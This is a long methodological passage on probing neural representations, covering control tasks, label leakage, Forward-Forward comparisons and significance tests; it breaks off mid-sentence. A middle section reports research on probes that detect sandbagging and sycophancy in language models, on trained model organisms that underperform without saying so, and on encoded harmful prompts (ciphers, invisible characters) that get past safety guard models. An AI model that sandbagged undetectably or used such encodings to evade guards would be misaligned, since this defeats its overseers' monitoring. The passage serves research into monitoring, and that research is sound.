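Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improves accuracy on the real tags but raises accuracy on the control task by more than 20 points. The more powerful probe can learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence that the representation organises words by part of speech.

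A later objection to selectivity is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. With the same linear probe, control accuracy is 6 points higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, probably because the first layer keeps more information about which word it received. Layer 2 therefore has higher selectivity, even though its accuracy on the real task is slightly lower. Comparing networks by selectivity can therefore penalise the one that retains more detail. Papers should report the two accuracies separately so that readers can see which one produces a difference in selectivity.

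The idea needs some adjustment for pictures. If every picture gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new pictures, so the control accuracy is at chance. This problem doesn't arise with words, because the same word appears both in the sentences used to fit the probe and in those used to test it.

The 100 classes in CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five, such as fish or flowers. A researcher can fit one probe to predict these groups and another to predict 20 random groups of five classes. The second probe can succeed only by learning an arbitrary list of classes for each group. If it does nearly as well as the first, the representation separates the individual classes but gives little sign of the natural grouping.

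A label leak also affects this control. If a probe can decode the true class from the label in the input, it can predict the natural group and the random group equally well, so both accuracies approach 100% and selectivity falls to about zero. With the label masked, any selectivity comes from the pictures.

### Readouts trained alongside the network

The detached readout of Wu and colleagues learns while the network is still training, with its gradients blocked from reaching the network, whereas an ordinary probe learns from a frozen network. Training them together produces a score for every pass through the data and avoids a separate fit at the end.

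The two methods should agree if the network's activations stop changing early enough in training. For fixed activations the readout's loss is convex, so continued training will bring the readout close to the fit that a later probe would find. If the network is still changing quickly when training stops, the readout will have fitted activations that the network no longer produces. The two methods can also use different images, because the co-trained readout is often trained on randomly cropped or mirrored ones.

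For backpropagation on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Wu and colleagues found that the readout's score differed from that of the network's own classifier by at most 0.37 percentage points at all four depths. This gives some reassurance that the readout did not lag badly behind the network, which would probably have lowered its score. Both classifiers learned during training, though, so it would still be useful to freeze the final networks and fit a new probe to each.

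Co-training is riskier with Forward-Forward. The network trains on pictures with correct labels and pictures with wrong ones, so the activations from training contain a label, and a readout that uses them can learn to read it. To avoid this, the researcher has to run a third copy of each picture with a neutral or masked label and train the readout only on that copy. The test pictures need the same neutral or masked label.

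The label-based networks in *The Price of Locality* receive the label as a learned pattern in a fourth input channel. In describing the readout, Wu and colleagues do not specify what that channel contains when they train or score the readout. The correct label was probably not present both times, because a readout with access to the first stage could probably have found it, and the scores are low. A mismatch between the labels used for training and scoring the readout would be harder to detect and could have made the scores too low.

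### Forward-Forward against backpropagation

The published comparisons on CIFAR-10 mostly favour backpropagation, but by very different amounts.

| Study | Network | How the authors scored it | Backpropagation | Forward-Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ResNets, 18 to 108 layers | Detached readout | 95.2–95.7% | 29.3–42.0% (five methods) |
| Wu and colleagues | Convolutional, 3, 6 and 9 layers | Own classifiers | 79.3%, 85.3%, 86.1% | 48.0%, 52.3%, 54.1% |
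| Wu and colleagues | Convolutional, 3 layers, separate experiment | Own classifiers | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Yousefiramandi | Plain convolutional | Own classifiers | 90.1% | 29.9% |
| Yousefiramandi | Network designed for Forward-Forward | Own classifiers | 93.9% | 89.0% |

The ResNet result is the only one in the table that uses the same kind of linear readout for both methods. The gap of more than 50 points is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Besides the question about labels, each network was trained only once, and the reported accuracy is the best test accuracy from 200 passes through the data. Reporting the best pass is unlikely to matter much for a 50-point gap, since using the final pass instead changed the gap between the methods with local classifiers and backpropagation by less than one point on the CIFAR datasets.

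The same experiment suggests that local learning alone doesn't explain the gap. The three methods that give each block its own classifier and put no label in the input scored between 87% and 90%, only about 5 to 8 points below backpropagation, depending on the method and the depth. On MNIST, all three matched backpropagation at 99.6% to 99.7%, so that dataset is too easy to distinguish the methods.

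Two experiments with three-layer convolutional networks gave results that are difficult to reconcile. Both networks have 32, 64 and 128 channels, but the gap is 31 points in one experiment and 2 in the other. One network was trained for 200 passes and the other for 50, with different training thresholds, but it isn't obvious why that would add 26 points to Forward-Forward's accuracy. The smaller gap deserves caution until someone replicates it.

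Yousefiramandi's results show how the training pictures can reverse a ranking. Random crops, colour changes and similar alterations usually help a network to generalise. On the network designed for Forward-Forward, backpropagation reached 93.9% with strong alterations and 87.4% with weak ones. Forward-Forward reached 89.0% with its own strong alterations, so it would have ranked above backpropagation with weak alterations because of the difference in training pictures. The 89.0% comes from a single run, and the Forward-Forward version also has more parameters, 6.74 million against 5.54 million.

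Even a perfectly matched probe can't show which part of a learning rule causes a difference. Forward-Forward changes both the objective and how errors reach the weights. Gong and colleagues separated these two changes in their two-layer network, which had trailed backpropagation by nearly ten points on CIFAR-10. They kept the goodness objective but let errors pass through the whole network, which raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 50.05%. Comparing the correct label with all nine wrong ones at once, instead of one at a time, raised it to 53.27%, which still left about half of the original gap.

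Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks, let errors pass freely within each block, and stopped them at the boundaries. Accuracy was 53.0% with one layer per block, 67.6% with three, and 78.7% with all 12 layers in one block. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7%. Letting errors pass through all the layers therefore closed almost 80% of the gap between one-layer blocks and backpropagation, compared with about 15% in the two-layer network.

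Depth may explain much of the disagreement, because a two-layer network has only one boundary for errors to cross. Wu and colleagues also caution that changing the blocks changes the number of goodness functions and optimisers. Both experiments used the networks' own classifiers. Fitting the same label-masked probe to each version would show whether the representation improves along with the accuracy or the network mainly gets better at choosing labels.

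### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose two probes score 90.6% and 90.0% on the same 10,000 test pictures. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.906 \times 0.094}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.900 \times 0.100}{10{,}000}} = 0.0042.$$

The difference of 0.006 is then $z = 1.4$ standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.15.

The errors of two probes are rarely independent, since a blurred or unusual picture is difficult for both. Suppose that both probes get 700 pictures wrong, that only the first is right on another 300, and that only the second is right on 240. McNemar's test uses only the 540 pictures on which exactly one probe is right. If the probes were equally good, these pictures should split about evenly, and

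$$z = \frac{300 - 240}{\sqrt{300 + 240}} = 2.6,$$

with a p-value of about 0.01. The accuracies are the same as before, but the test now uses the fact that the probes faced the same pictures.

A small calculation confirms that the two tests differ because the probes share errors. If their errors were independent, both probes would be wrong on only 0.094 × 0.100 × 10,000 = 94 pictures. The first alone would be right on 906 and the second alone on 846. McNemar's formula would then give $60/\sqrt{1752} = 1.4$, which agrees with the first test. Researchers need to save each probe's answer for every picture to run the paired test, because it can't be computed from the two accuracies alone.

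The p-value of 0.01 applies to these two trained networks. It means the first probe would probably still do better on a new set of similar pictures. The test doesn't compare one training run with another, so even with a million test pictures it couldn't show whether the first probe would still do better if someone retrained both networks from different random starting weights.

If a method's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $0.4\sqrt{2}$, or 0.57 points. Two runs of the *same* method would then differ by at least 0.6 points about 29% of the time, and with 10,000 test pictures McNemar's test would often give a significant result. The two networks would indeed differ, but the learning rule would not be the cause.

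Yousefiramandi's experiments show that this is a practical problem. On CIFAR-100, he compared the cumulative method with a version that restores the training signal that later blocks lose. With a more powerful probe on the frozen features, the new version did better by 0.62 points for the first seed but worse by 0.66 and 0.77 points for the other two. A comparison using only the first seed would have given the opposite ranking to the other two. The new version was worse for all three seeds when measured by the networks' own classifiers. McNemar's test gave p-values of 0.08, 0.0015 and 0.0005, but the consistent direction is better evidence about the methods than any one of these values.

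In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, changing the seed altered more answers than changing the method. Two methods trained with the same seed gave different answers for about 7% of the test images, while two runs of the same method with different seeds differed on nearly 9%.

One of those methods scored 0.35 points below another on average over three seeds. Resampling the test pictures gave a 95% interval from −0.62 to −0.08, which excludes zero. But the difference varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.26 points, as Yousefiramandi also reports. The standard error of the mean difference is therefore $0.26/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.15, which gives $t = 2.3$ and a p-value of about 0.15. With three pairs of runs, $t$ has to exceed 4.3 to reach the usual 5% level.

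To support a claim about learning rules, a researcher should therefore train each network several times, fit a new probe to every run, and treat the run as the unit of analysis. Refitting the probe on the same network doesn't count as another run. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points, the standard error of the difference between methods is 0.25 points with five runs per method, so a gap of 0.6 points is barely large enough to distinguish from variation between runs.

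## When no fixed dimensions carry the label

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the answer a probe is meant to find can appear in any of them. The system prompt, which comes before the user's message, may tell the model to answer badly. Any written reasoning may state what the model is about to do, and the reply itself may reveal the answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to recognise when a model gives in to a user's false claim or strong opinion. They used the activation at the end of the conversation, after the model's reply, so the probes may partly have recognised the words of agreement.

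### Removing the words

The equivalent of zeroing label pixels is to remove the revealing tokens from all the fitting, validation and test texts, run the model again, and fit a new probe. The difference between the new and original probes' scores shows how much the original score depended on those tokens.

Deleting only the activations at the revealing tokens isn't enough, because activations at later tokens also depend on the revealing ones. Most language models process text from left to right, so activations from before the revealing tokens can't depend on them. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) relies on this when testing whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It uses the activation at the end of the question, before the answer, because a later activation could reflect how well the model knows the answer.

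Finding every token that reveals the label is harder than finding ten pixels, because the same intention can be expressed in many ways. One check is to train a simple text classifier on the filtered texts. If it still predicts the label, the filter has missed something.

The main study of such filtering is *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three dishonest replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The dishonest reply has the higher score in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard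 deviation, and the means are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}).$$

The study tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. It filtered out tokens that gave textual evidence of the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. This filtering is already standard in evaluations of monitors that read a model's output. With the filter, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

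The researchers also trained "model organisms", models that show a behaviour without mentioning it in their output. On these models, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging, which is almost no better than chance. By the formula above, the distance between the classes shrinks from 0.91 to 0.29 standard deviations for bias and from 1.73 to 0.04 for sandbagging.

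### What a fall in the score can mean

The obvious explanation is that the probe relied on the text, but the filter may also have removed what the model needed to represent the behaviour. Suppose a researcher uses a system prompt to instruct a model to fail a chemistry test. Without the prompt, the model may answer correctly, leaving no sandbagging to detect. The researcher could keep the wrong answers and run the model on them without the prompt, but its activations might then contain no sign of an intention to fail, because the input no longer includes an instruction to do so.

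*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. Excluding the 50 most telling words removed every positive example from the test set, so AUROC could not be calculated. Filtering worked better for sentiment, where a classifier based on word counts lost 14 points and a transferred probe lost only about 2, falling from 0.966 to 0.944. The probe evidently relied on more than the excluded words.

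The model organisms are useful here because their behaviour comes from training, not from an instruction that the filter would remove. Their low scores support the view that probes rely heavily on text. This evidence is not conclusive, because training also changes the model, and a trained behaviour may produce different activations than an instructed one.

A probe's score can also fall because the probe was fitted and scored under different conditions, like the image probe that was fitted with labels and scored without them. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed highly predictive words, and concludes that the probes relied on surface features. A probe with no information would score 0.5. These probes ranked over 90% of pairs of examples from the two classes the wrong way round, so reversing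 their scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The activations therefore still separated the two classes, though the difference may have had nothing to do with intent.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows why refitting matters. Devbunova tested whether activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. A standard probe, fitted on benchmark questions and casual user requests of matched length, classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests. It also classified 94.5% of ordinary requests rewritten in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, as tests, and it missed every test question in conversational form.

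Devbunova then fitted a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted the label. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and none of the conversational test questions, so the activations contained a better signal than the one the first probe had used. It is less certain that this signal is awareness of being tested, because the conversational test questions all came from one dataset and the ordinary requests from another. The new probe was tested on the same datasets, so it may have learned to tell them apart.

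To narrow down why a probe's score fell, a researcher can count how often the model still shows the behaviour after filtering, and refit the probe on the filtered texts. The researcher can also delete the same number of neutral tokens from another copy of each text. If the score falls just as much, damage to the text is a more likely cause than the loss of revealing words.

### Fitting on plain prompts and scoring on encoded ones

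A researcher can also disguise telling words, rather than remove them, and test whether the probe still works. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unread or Unenforced?* with two content guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which are language models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. When a guard lets through an encoded harmful prompt, it may have either failed to decode the prompt or decoded it and still returned "safe". They fitted a linear probe on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, all in plain text. They then scored it, without refitting, on the same prompts in 19 encodings, including ciphers, look-alike letters and text with invisible characters between the letters.

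Refitting the probe on encoded prompts would have been circular here, because a new probe could separate the two sets of encoded prompts using any difference between them, even if the guard had decoded nothing. A probe fitted on plain text can separate them only if the encoded activations contain something that resembles what it learned from readable prompts.

Length can also meet that requirement, since the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length and the encodings preserved the difference. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings still gave a usable signal as Zhang and colleagues added checks.

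| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels freely | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffle labels only among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Also require a score clearly above those for encodings the base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
| Also score only prompts not used for fitting | 3 | 4 |

The general language models that the guards were built from could not decode 12 and 14 of the encodings at all. If the guards could not decode them either, at least 10 of the first 17 results and 7 of the first 12 were false positives.

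The last check was necessary because a probe fitted on 200 examples could learn individual prompts and recognise them in a different encoding. Holding out prompts as well as encodings lowered the highest AUROC from 0.985 to 0.845. A probe fitted and tested on separate plain-text prompts scored 0.935 at the same point in the guard, so encoding made the content harder to read, but it was still largely readable.

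Out of 100 harmful prompts with invisible characters, Llama Guard let through about 8 in which the probe detected the harmful content, and WildGuard let through about 7. Without the held-out prompts, these figures would have been 17 and 23. For the ciphers, Zhang and colleagues report that they could not measure decoding, and they don't conclude that none took place. This is the right way to treat a failed transfer, since the guard may represent decoded text in a different direction from plain text. A successful transfer is stronger evidence if length and memory can't explain it.

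### Comparing the probe with a classifier of the text

A researcher who can't remove every clue to the label can still measure how well the remaining ones predict the label without the model. To do this, the researcher trains the best possible classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and the same split, and compares it with the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and a classifier trained on the prompt's words.

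The text classifier often uses TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text but rare in the collection. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of authorship, uses a broader set of baselines. One classifier uses short sequences of characters, another uses words and word pairs, and a third uses 14 statistics such as text length and punctuation. A fourth baseline averages the tokens' input embeddings, the vectors that enter the network's first layer.

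Braun used similar features and added statistics from another language model that had not been trained on the texts. In one test, on the WikiMIA set of Wikipedia passages from before and after a model's training cutoff, this baseline told the earlier passages from the later ones with about 86% accuracy without using the model under test. The topics and wording had changed over time, so a probe's success on these texts can't show that the model remembers the earlier ones.

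Braun also compared training and validation texts from the Pile, a large text collection. The baseline scored between 49% and 52%, and the probe detected no familiarity in any of the four comparisons. The models had seen most of this text only about once, so a weak or absent signal is plausible.

A harder test used a model whose developers had deliberately included a random half of a benchmark's questions in its training data, 7 or 50 times each. The text baseline was again close to guessing. One of four tests, oddly one on the questions repeated only 7 times, gave a p-value of 0.0075. This rose to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty of a correction used in the test. The probe therefore gave no reliable evidence of familiarity even here.

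Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's is less straightforward than it looks. In Braun's simulations, increasing the number of baseline features from 96 to 1,200 lowered the baseline's accuracy from 65% to 57%, because a classifier with more features needs more examples. The apparent advantage of the probe grew accordingly. A test based on its size raised a false alarm in 3% of cases with the small baseline and 99% with the large one, although there was nothing to find. Braun therefore compares accuracy across layers, using weights $w_\ell$ that add up to zero:

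$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\mathrm{acc}_\ell - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{text}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\mathrm{acc}_\ell.$$

The baseline's accuracy cancels out, but this comparison needs a further correction because text differences can be easier to read in some layers than in others. That correction caused the uncertainty in the harder test.

Probes sometimes beat text classifiers by a wide margin. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether activations show which capabilities a user's request calls for. An answer counted as correct only if all three parts of the classification were right. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0%, against 86.0% for the best text baseline. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probe scored 60.5% and the best baseline 38.6%. The probe's accuracy also fell sharply, but its lead grew from 8 points to 22, which suggests it used more than the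 surface cues the baselines relied on.

The baseline also has to receive the same text as the model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a classifier given only the prompt, but only modestly before the model wrote out its reasoning and substantially afterwards. The study concludes that the reasoning added information about the decision, but the model had processed the written reasoning by then and the classifier had not. A classifier given both the prompt and the reasoning would show how much of the gain came from the text itself.

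### Erasing the label from the activations

Finding every revealing word is laborious. Concept erasure methods instead leave the text unchanged and remove the label from the activations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, iterative nullspace projection. The researcher fits a linear classifier for the unwanted property and removes the part of each activation that the classifier uses. A new classifier may still predict the property from another direction, so the researcher repeats the two steps until no linear classifier succeeds.

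*LEACE* (2023) achieves this in one step with a formula. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. One half of the proof is short. For any loss $L$ that is convex in the prediction, replacing each activation $a$ of class $y$ by the class average can only lower the expected loss (Jensen's inequality), so

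$$\mathbb{E}\,L(Wa+b,\,y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,L(W\,\mathbb{E}[a \mid y]+b,\,y).$$

If all the class averages equal $\mu$, the prediction on the right is $W\mu + b$ for every example, which is a constant.

However, the class averages differ both because of the leak and because of what the network has computed from the data. In the two-unit example, the average activation is (2, 0.5) for one class and (−2, −0.5) for the other, where the 2 comes from the written label and the 0.5 from the picture. To make the averages equal, erasure has to remove the whole direction (2, 0.5). The only combination of the units left is $-0.5a_1 + 2a_2$, which averages −1 + 1 = 0 for the first class and also 0 for the second. A probe on what remains scores 50%, while masking the label in the input gives the correct 69.1%. Networks with larger or smaller data shifts would also score 50% after erasure, so comparing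 their scores would no longer reveal the differences between them.

Erasure can also leave part of the leak behind, because it removes only what a linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of projection to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank examples better than chance after erasure. Suppose one class has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and every score in the other class is 0. Both classes average zero, but the AUROC is 0.75.

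Erasure is safer when the unwanted variable is independent of the class. For example, a researcher could write random labels on the pictures and erase those labels instead of the true class. In the two-unit example, this removes unit 1 and gives the correct 69.1%. But if the data also shift unit 1, erasure loses that information, just as deleting the unit would. Using random labels also requires running the network again, so masking would take no more work.

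*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) discusses this loss of useful information and ways to reduce it. The SPLINCE method, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines, removes the activations' covariance with the unwanted property while preserving their covariance with the task label. This can help if the property is gender and the task is to recognise professions. If the unwanted property is the class that the probe should predict, the method would have to both set the same covariance to zero and leave it unchanged, which is possible only if it was already zero.

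## What the scores show about a representation

A masked score of 80% supports only some claims about a representation. Belinkov observes that researchers have taken good probe scores as evidence of a representation's quality, of how readable its information is, or even of how the network does its task, often without defining these terms. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
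|---|---|
| A linear classifier can read the class from new examples without the label | A masked score on test activations that is clearly above guessing |
| Training made the class easier to read | The same probe on the raw input and on untrained networks of the same shape |
| The network uses the class information | An experiment that alters the activations and measures the effect on the network's output |
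| The representation is better in general | Scores on several tasks, including some the network wasn't trained for |

### Amount of information and ease of extraction

With the label masked, an activation is a function of the data part of the input, $a = g(x)$. The data processing inequality then gives

$$I(Y; g(x)) \le I(Y; x).$$

The mutual information $I(Y; x)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $x$ reduces the uncertainty about the class $Y$. For ten equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. If an MNIST picture always determines its digit, the picture contains all 3.32 bits, and no layer can contain more. If the input includes the true label, the label alone supplies 3.32 bits.

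Usually the two sides of the inequality are equal. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove this for the language model BERT, assuming that it never produces the same activation twice. In principle, someone could then work back from the activations to the sentence, so a second use of the inequality gives

$$I(Y; x) \ge I(Y; g(x)) \ge I(Y; g^{-1}(g(x))) = I(Y; x).$$

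The same argument applies to any layer that gives different pictures different activations, which an untrained layer can do as well as a trained one. The raw picture is as good as any representation if we judge by the amount of information, and the representations in many networks are equally good.

Probe scores differ between representations because they measure how easily a probe can extract the class. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each +1 or −1 at random, and the class is whether they are equal. The pixels determine the class, so they hold one bit of information about it. But both classes have the same average picture, (0, 0), so by the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe can't achieve a lower loss than guessing. Now suppose a layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$. Equal pixels give (2, 0) or (0, 2), and unequal ones give (0, 0). A linear probe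 can now be right every time by adding the two outputs, although the layer provides no new information.

### Strong probes or simple ones

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if probing is meant to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the strongest probe they can find. A probe $q$ with average cross-entropy $H_q$ satisfies

$$H_q(Y \mid a) = H(Y \mid a) + \text{error}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(Y; a) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid a),$$

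because the error, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. If a linear probe on MNIST activations has a loss of 0.9 bits per label and a deep probe 0.3 bits, the activations contain at least 2.42 bits according to the first and at least 3.02 according to the second. Both bounds are true, but the second is tighter. On this view it makes no difference whether the probe finds the class in the representation or learns the task itself.

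Pimentel and colleagues tested the idea on parts of speech in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. BERT's activations gave more information than fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector, in only five languages. The gain for English was 0.16 bits. For Turkish, the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText. The true amount can't be lower, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this result to the limited training data. Even with strong probes, then, the scores partly depended on how easy the task was to learn from the available examples, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

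One reason to use simple probes is that a sufficiently strong probe could recognise the digits from the pixels, so it would give nearly every network a high score and hide the differences between them. Another is that a linear probe shows what the next layer could use in one step, because a unit in that layer also begins by computing a weighted sum. However, "simple" could mean many things, and a linear probe may miss structure that a slightly stronger one would find.

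Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of probe part of the definition. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed probes, they define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid a) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[a](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid a).$$

The first quantity is the lowest loss that any probe in the family can reach, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without the activation. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, the pixels in the two-pixel example contain 0 bits of usable information and the layer contains 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information, but a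 reader can use only the plain text.

They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that the inequality still holds, because features create no new information and only make existing information more usable. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply to Pimentel and colleagues that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. They treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how the network arranges the information, and researchers should choose the family for reasons from outside the theory.

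*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimates of usable information assume the fitting and held-out data have the same distribution. If the network has memorised its training examples, its training and test activations have different distributions. In that case, only a probe fitted on examples the network wasn't trained on estimates the linearly usable information in the activations for new pictures.

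Usable information also doesn't measure how many examples the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this by calculating how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the activations but only the sender has the labels. In the paper's online code, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then fit the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, refitting on all the labels sent so far before each new block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

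For example, suppose 10,000 pictures in ten classes are split into blocks of 100, 900 and 9,000. The labels in the first block take 332 bits for any network. If network A's probes need 0.8 bits per label in the second block and 0.4 in the third, while network B's need 2.0 and 0.7, the totals are 4,652 bits for A and 8,432 for B. Probes fitted on all 10,000 pictures might still be equally accurate for both networks, but A's representation lets a probe learn from fewer examples.

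Voita and Titov tested their measure on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. On the word-embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the control task than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the online code for the control labels was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Code length also separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy on the first layer above the embeddings was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long.

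Hewitt and colleagues point out that measuring description length still requires choosing a family of probes. When comparing networks, it is also important to calculate the code length on pictures they weren't trained on, because memorised labels could make the code very short.

The dispute over probe strength is still open. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, treat their scores as relative to the decoder. They tried to reconstruct the input of each convolutional layer from its output, and compared trained weights with random ones. When they replaced the linear decoder with the widest nonlinear one, the sign of the difference stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases. A similar check with class labels would be useful, fitting both a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer to each network. If both probes rank the networks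 the same way, the choice of probe matters less.

### Reading the masked and unmasked scores together

An unmasked score comes from a probe fitted and scored with the true labels in the inputs.

| Unmasked score | Masked score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The label reaches the layer, and a linear probe finds little class information from the data |
| High | High | A linear probe can read the class from the data, whether or not it also reads the label |
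| Low | Low | A linear probe can read neither the label nor the class of the data |

Low masked and unmasked scores would be surprising in the early layers of a Forward-Forward network, because the network needs the label to do its task. The first thing to rule out would be a poorly fitted probe. A masked score much higher than the unmasked one would also be odd, since the label gives the probe more information. This could happen if the label switches off useful units, but a mistake in the code is at least as likely.

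The gap between the scores does not measure the share of the representation that comes from the label. The two-unit example, with a label shift of 2 and a data shift of 0.5, shows why.

| What shifts the activations | Accuracy | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 97.7% | 0.91 bits |
| Data only | 69.1% | 0.16 bits |
| Label and data | 98.0% | 0.92 bits |

Removing the label lowers accuracy by 28.9 percentage points, and removing the data's contribution lowers it by 0.3. The label alone, however, raises accuracy 47.7 points above guessing. These effects are not additive because the label and the data give the probe the same information. Measuring in bits has the same problem, since the separate amounts total 1.07 bits about a class that has only 1 bit of uncertainty.

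The gap also depends on how good the features are. It is 47.7 points with a data shift of 0, 28.9 with a shift of 0.5 and 14.6 with a shift of 1, although the label shifts the activations by the same amount in all three networks. A comparison should therefore use the masked scores. The unmasked score is useful mainly for checking whether the label reaches the layer.

### Why a masked score can be low

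A low masked score has four possible explanations. The network may have learned poor features. It may respond badly to an input without a normal label, which comparing different replacements for the label can reveal. It may encode the class in a way that a linear probe can't use. Or what it has learned may appear in its activations only when the input includes a label.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the encoding caused low probe accuracy. Researchers trained linear probes on a language model of the board game Othello, itself trained on game records, to predict which squares held black pieces and which held white. Accuracy was only 62% to 75%. It rose to 99% when the probes instead predicted which pieces belonged to the player about to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one answer into the other.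 But a piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's, and a linear probe can't combine ownership and turn in this way, as in the two-pixel example.

Forward-Forward networks may need the label because they learn to judge whether label and data match. Consider a layer that receives $s = +1$ or $-1$ from the picture, depending on its class, and a label $u$ that is also +1 or −1. It computes

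$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + u - 1), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-s - u - 1).$$

If the label matches the picture, one of the units outputs 1, so the goodness is 1. If the label is wrong, both output 0. The network therefore classifies every picture correctly by trying both labels and choosing the one with the higher goodness. With the label masked, $u = 0$ and both units output 0 for both classes, so the masked probe scores only 50% despite the network's perfect accuracy.

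Averaging the activations over both labels gives (0.5, 0) for one class and (0, 0.5) for the other, so a linear probe can separate the classes without error. A masked probe could do the same if the layer subtracted 0.5 instead of 1, because the matching unit would then output 0.5 even without a label. A matching network therefore doesn't always fail the masked test.

Even when every label is tried, the goodness values are a function of the picture alone, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more class information than the picture does. The extra passes make that information easier to use. This would fit the advantage of goodness values over activations in Yousefiramandi's networks.

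| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Fit new probes with random labels and with the average over all labels |
| Nonlinear code | Fit a stronger probe to the activations and to the raw pixels |
| Network needs a label to compare with the data | Fit a linear classifier to the goodness values for every label |
| Poor features | Run all the other checks and see whether the scores stay low |

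The stronger probe may do most of the recognition itself, so its score should be compared with its score on raw pixels. For Forward-Forward, it is best to report both the masked score, which measures what someone could reuse from a single pass without a label, and the accuracy from trying every label, which measures how well the network classifies.

### What training added

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's can be misleading about what training added. Suppose a linear classifier scores 92% on the pixels and 90% on a layer's activations. The difference is −2 points, but the classifier on the activations may correctly classify many pictures that the one on the pixels gets wrong.

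Hewitt and colleagues address this by joining the baseline $B$ and the activation $a$ into one vector. Their measure, conditional probing, is

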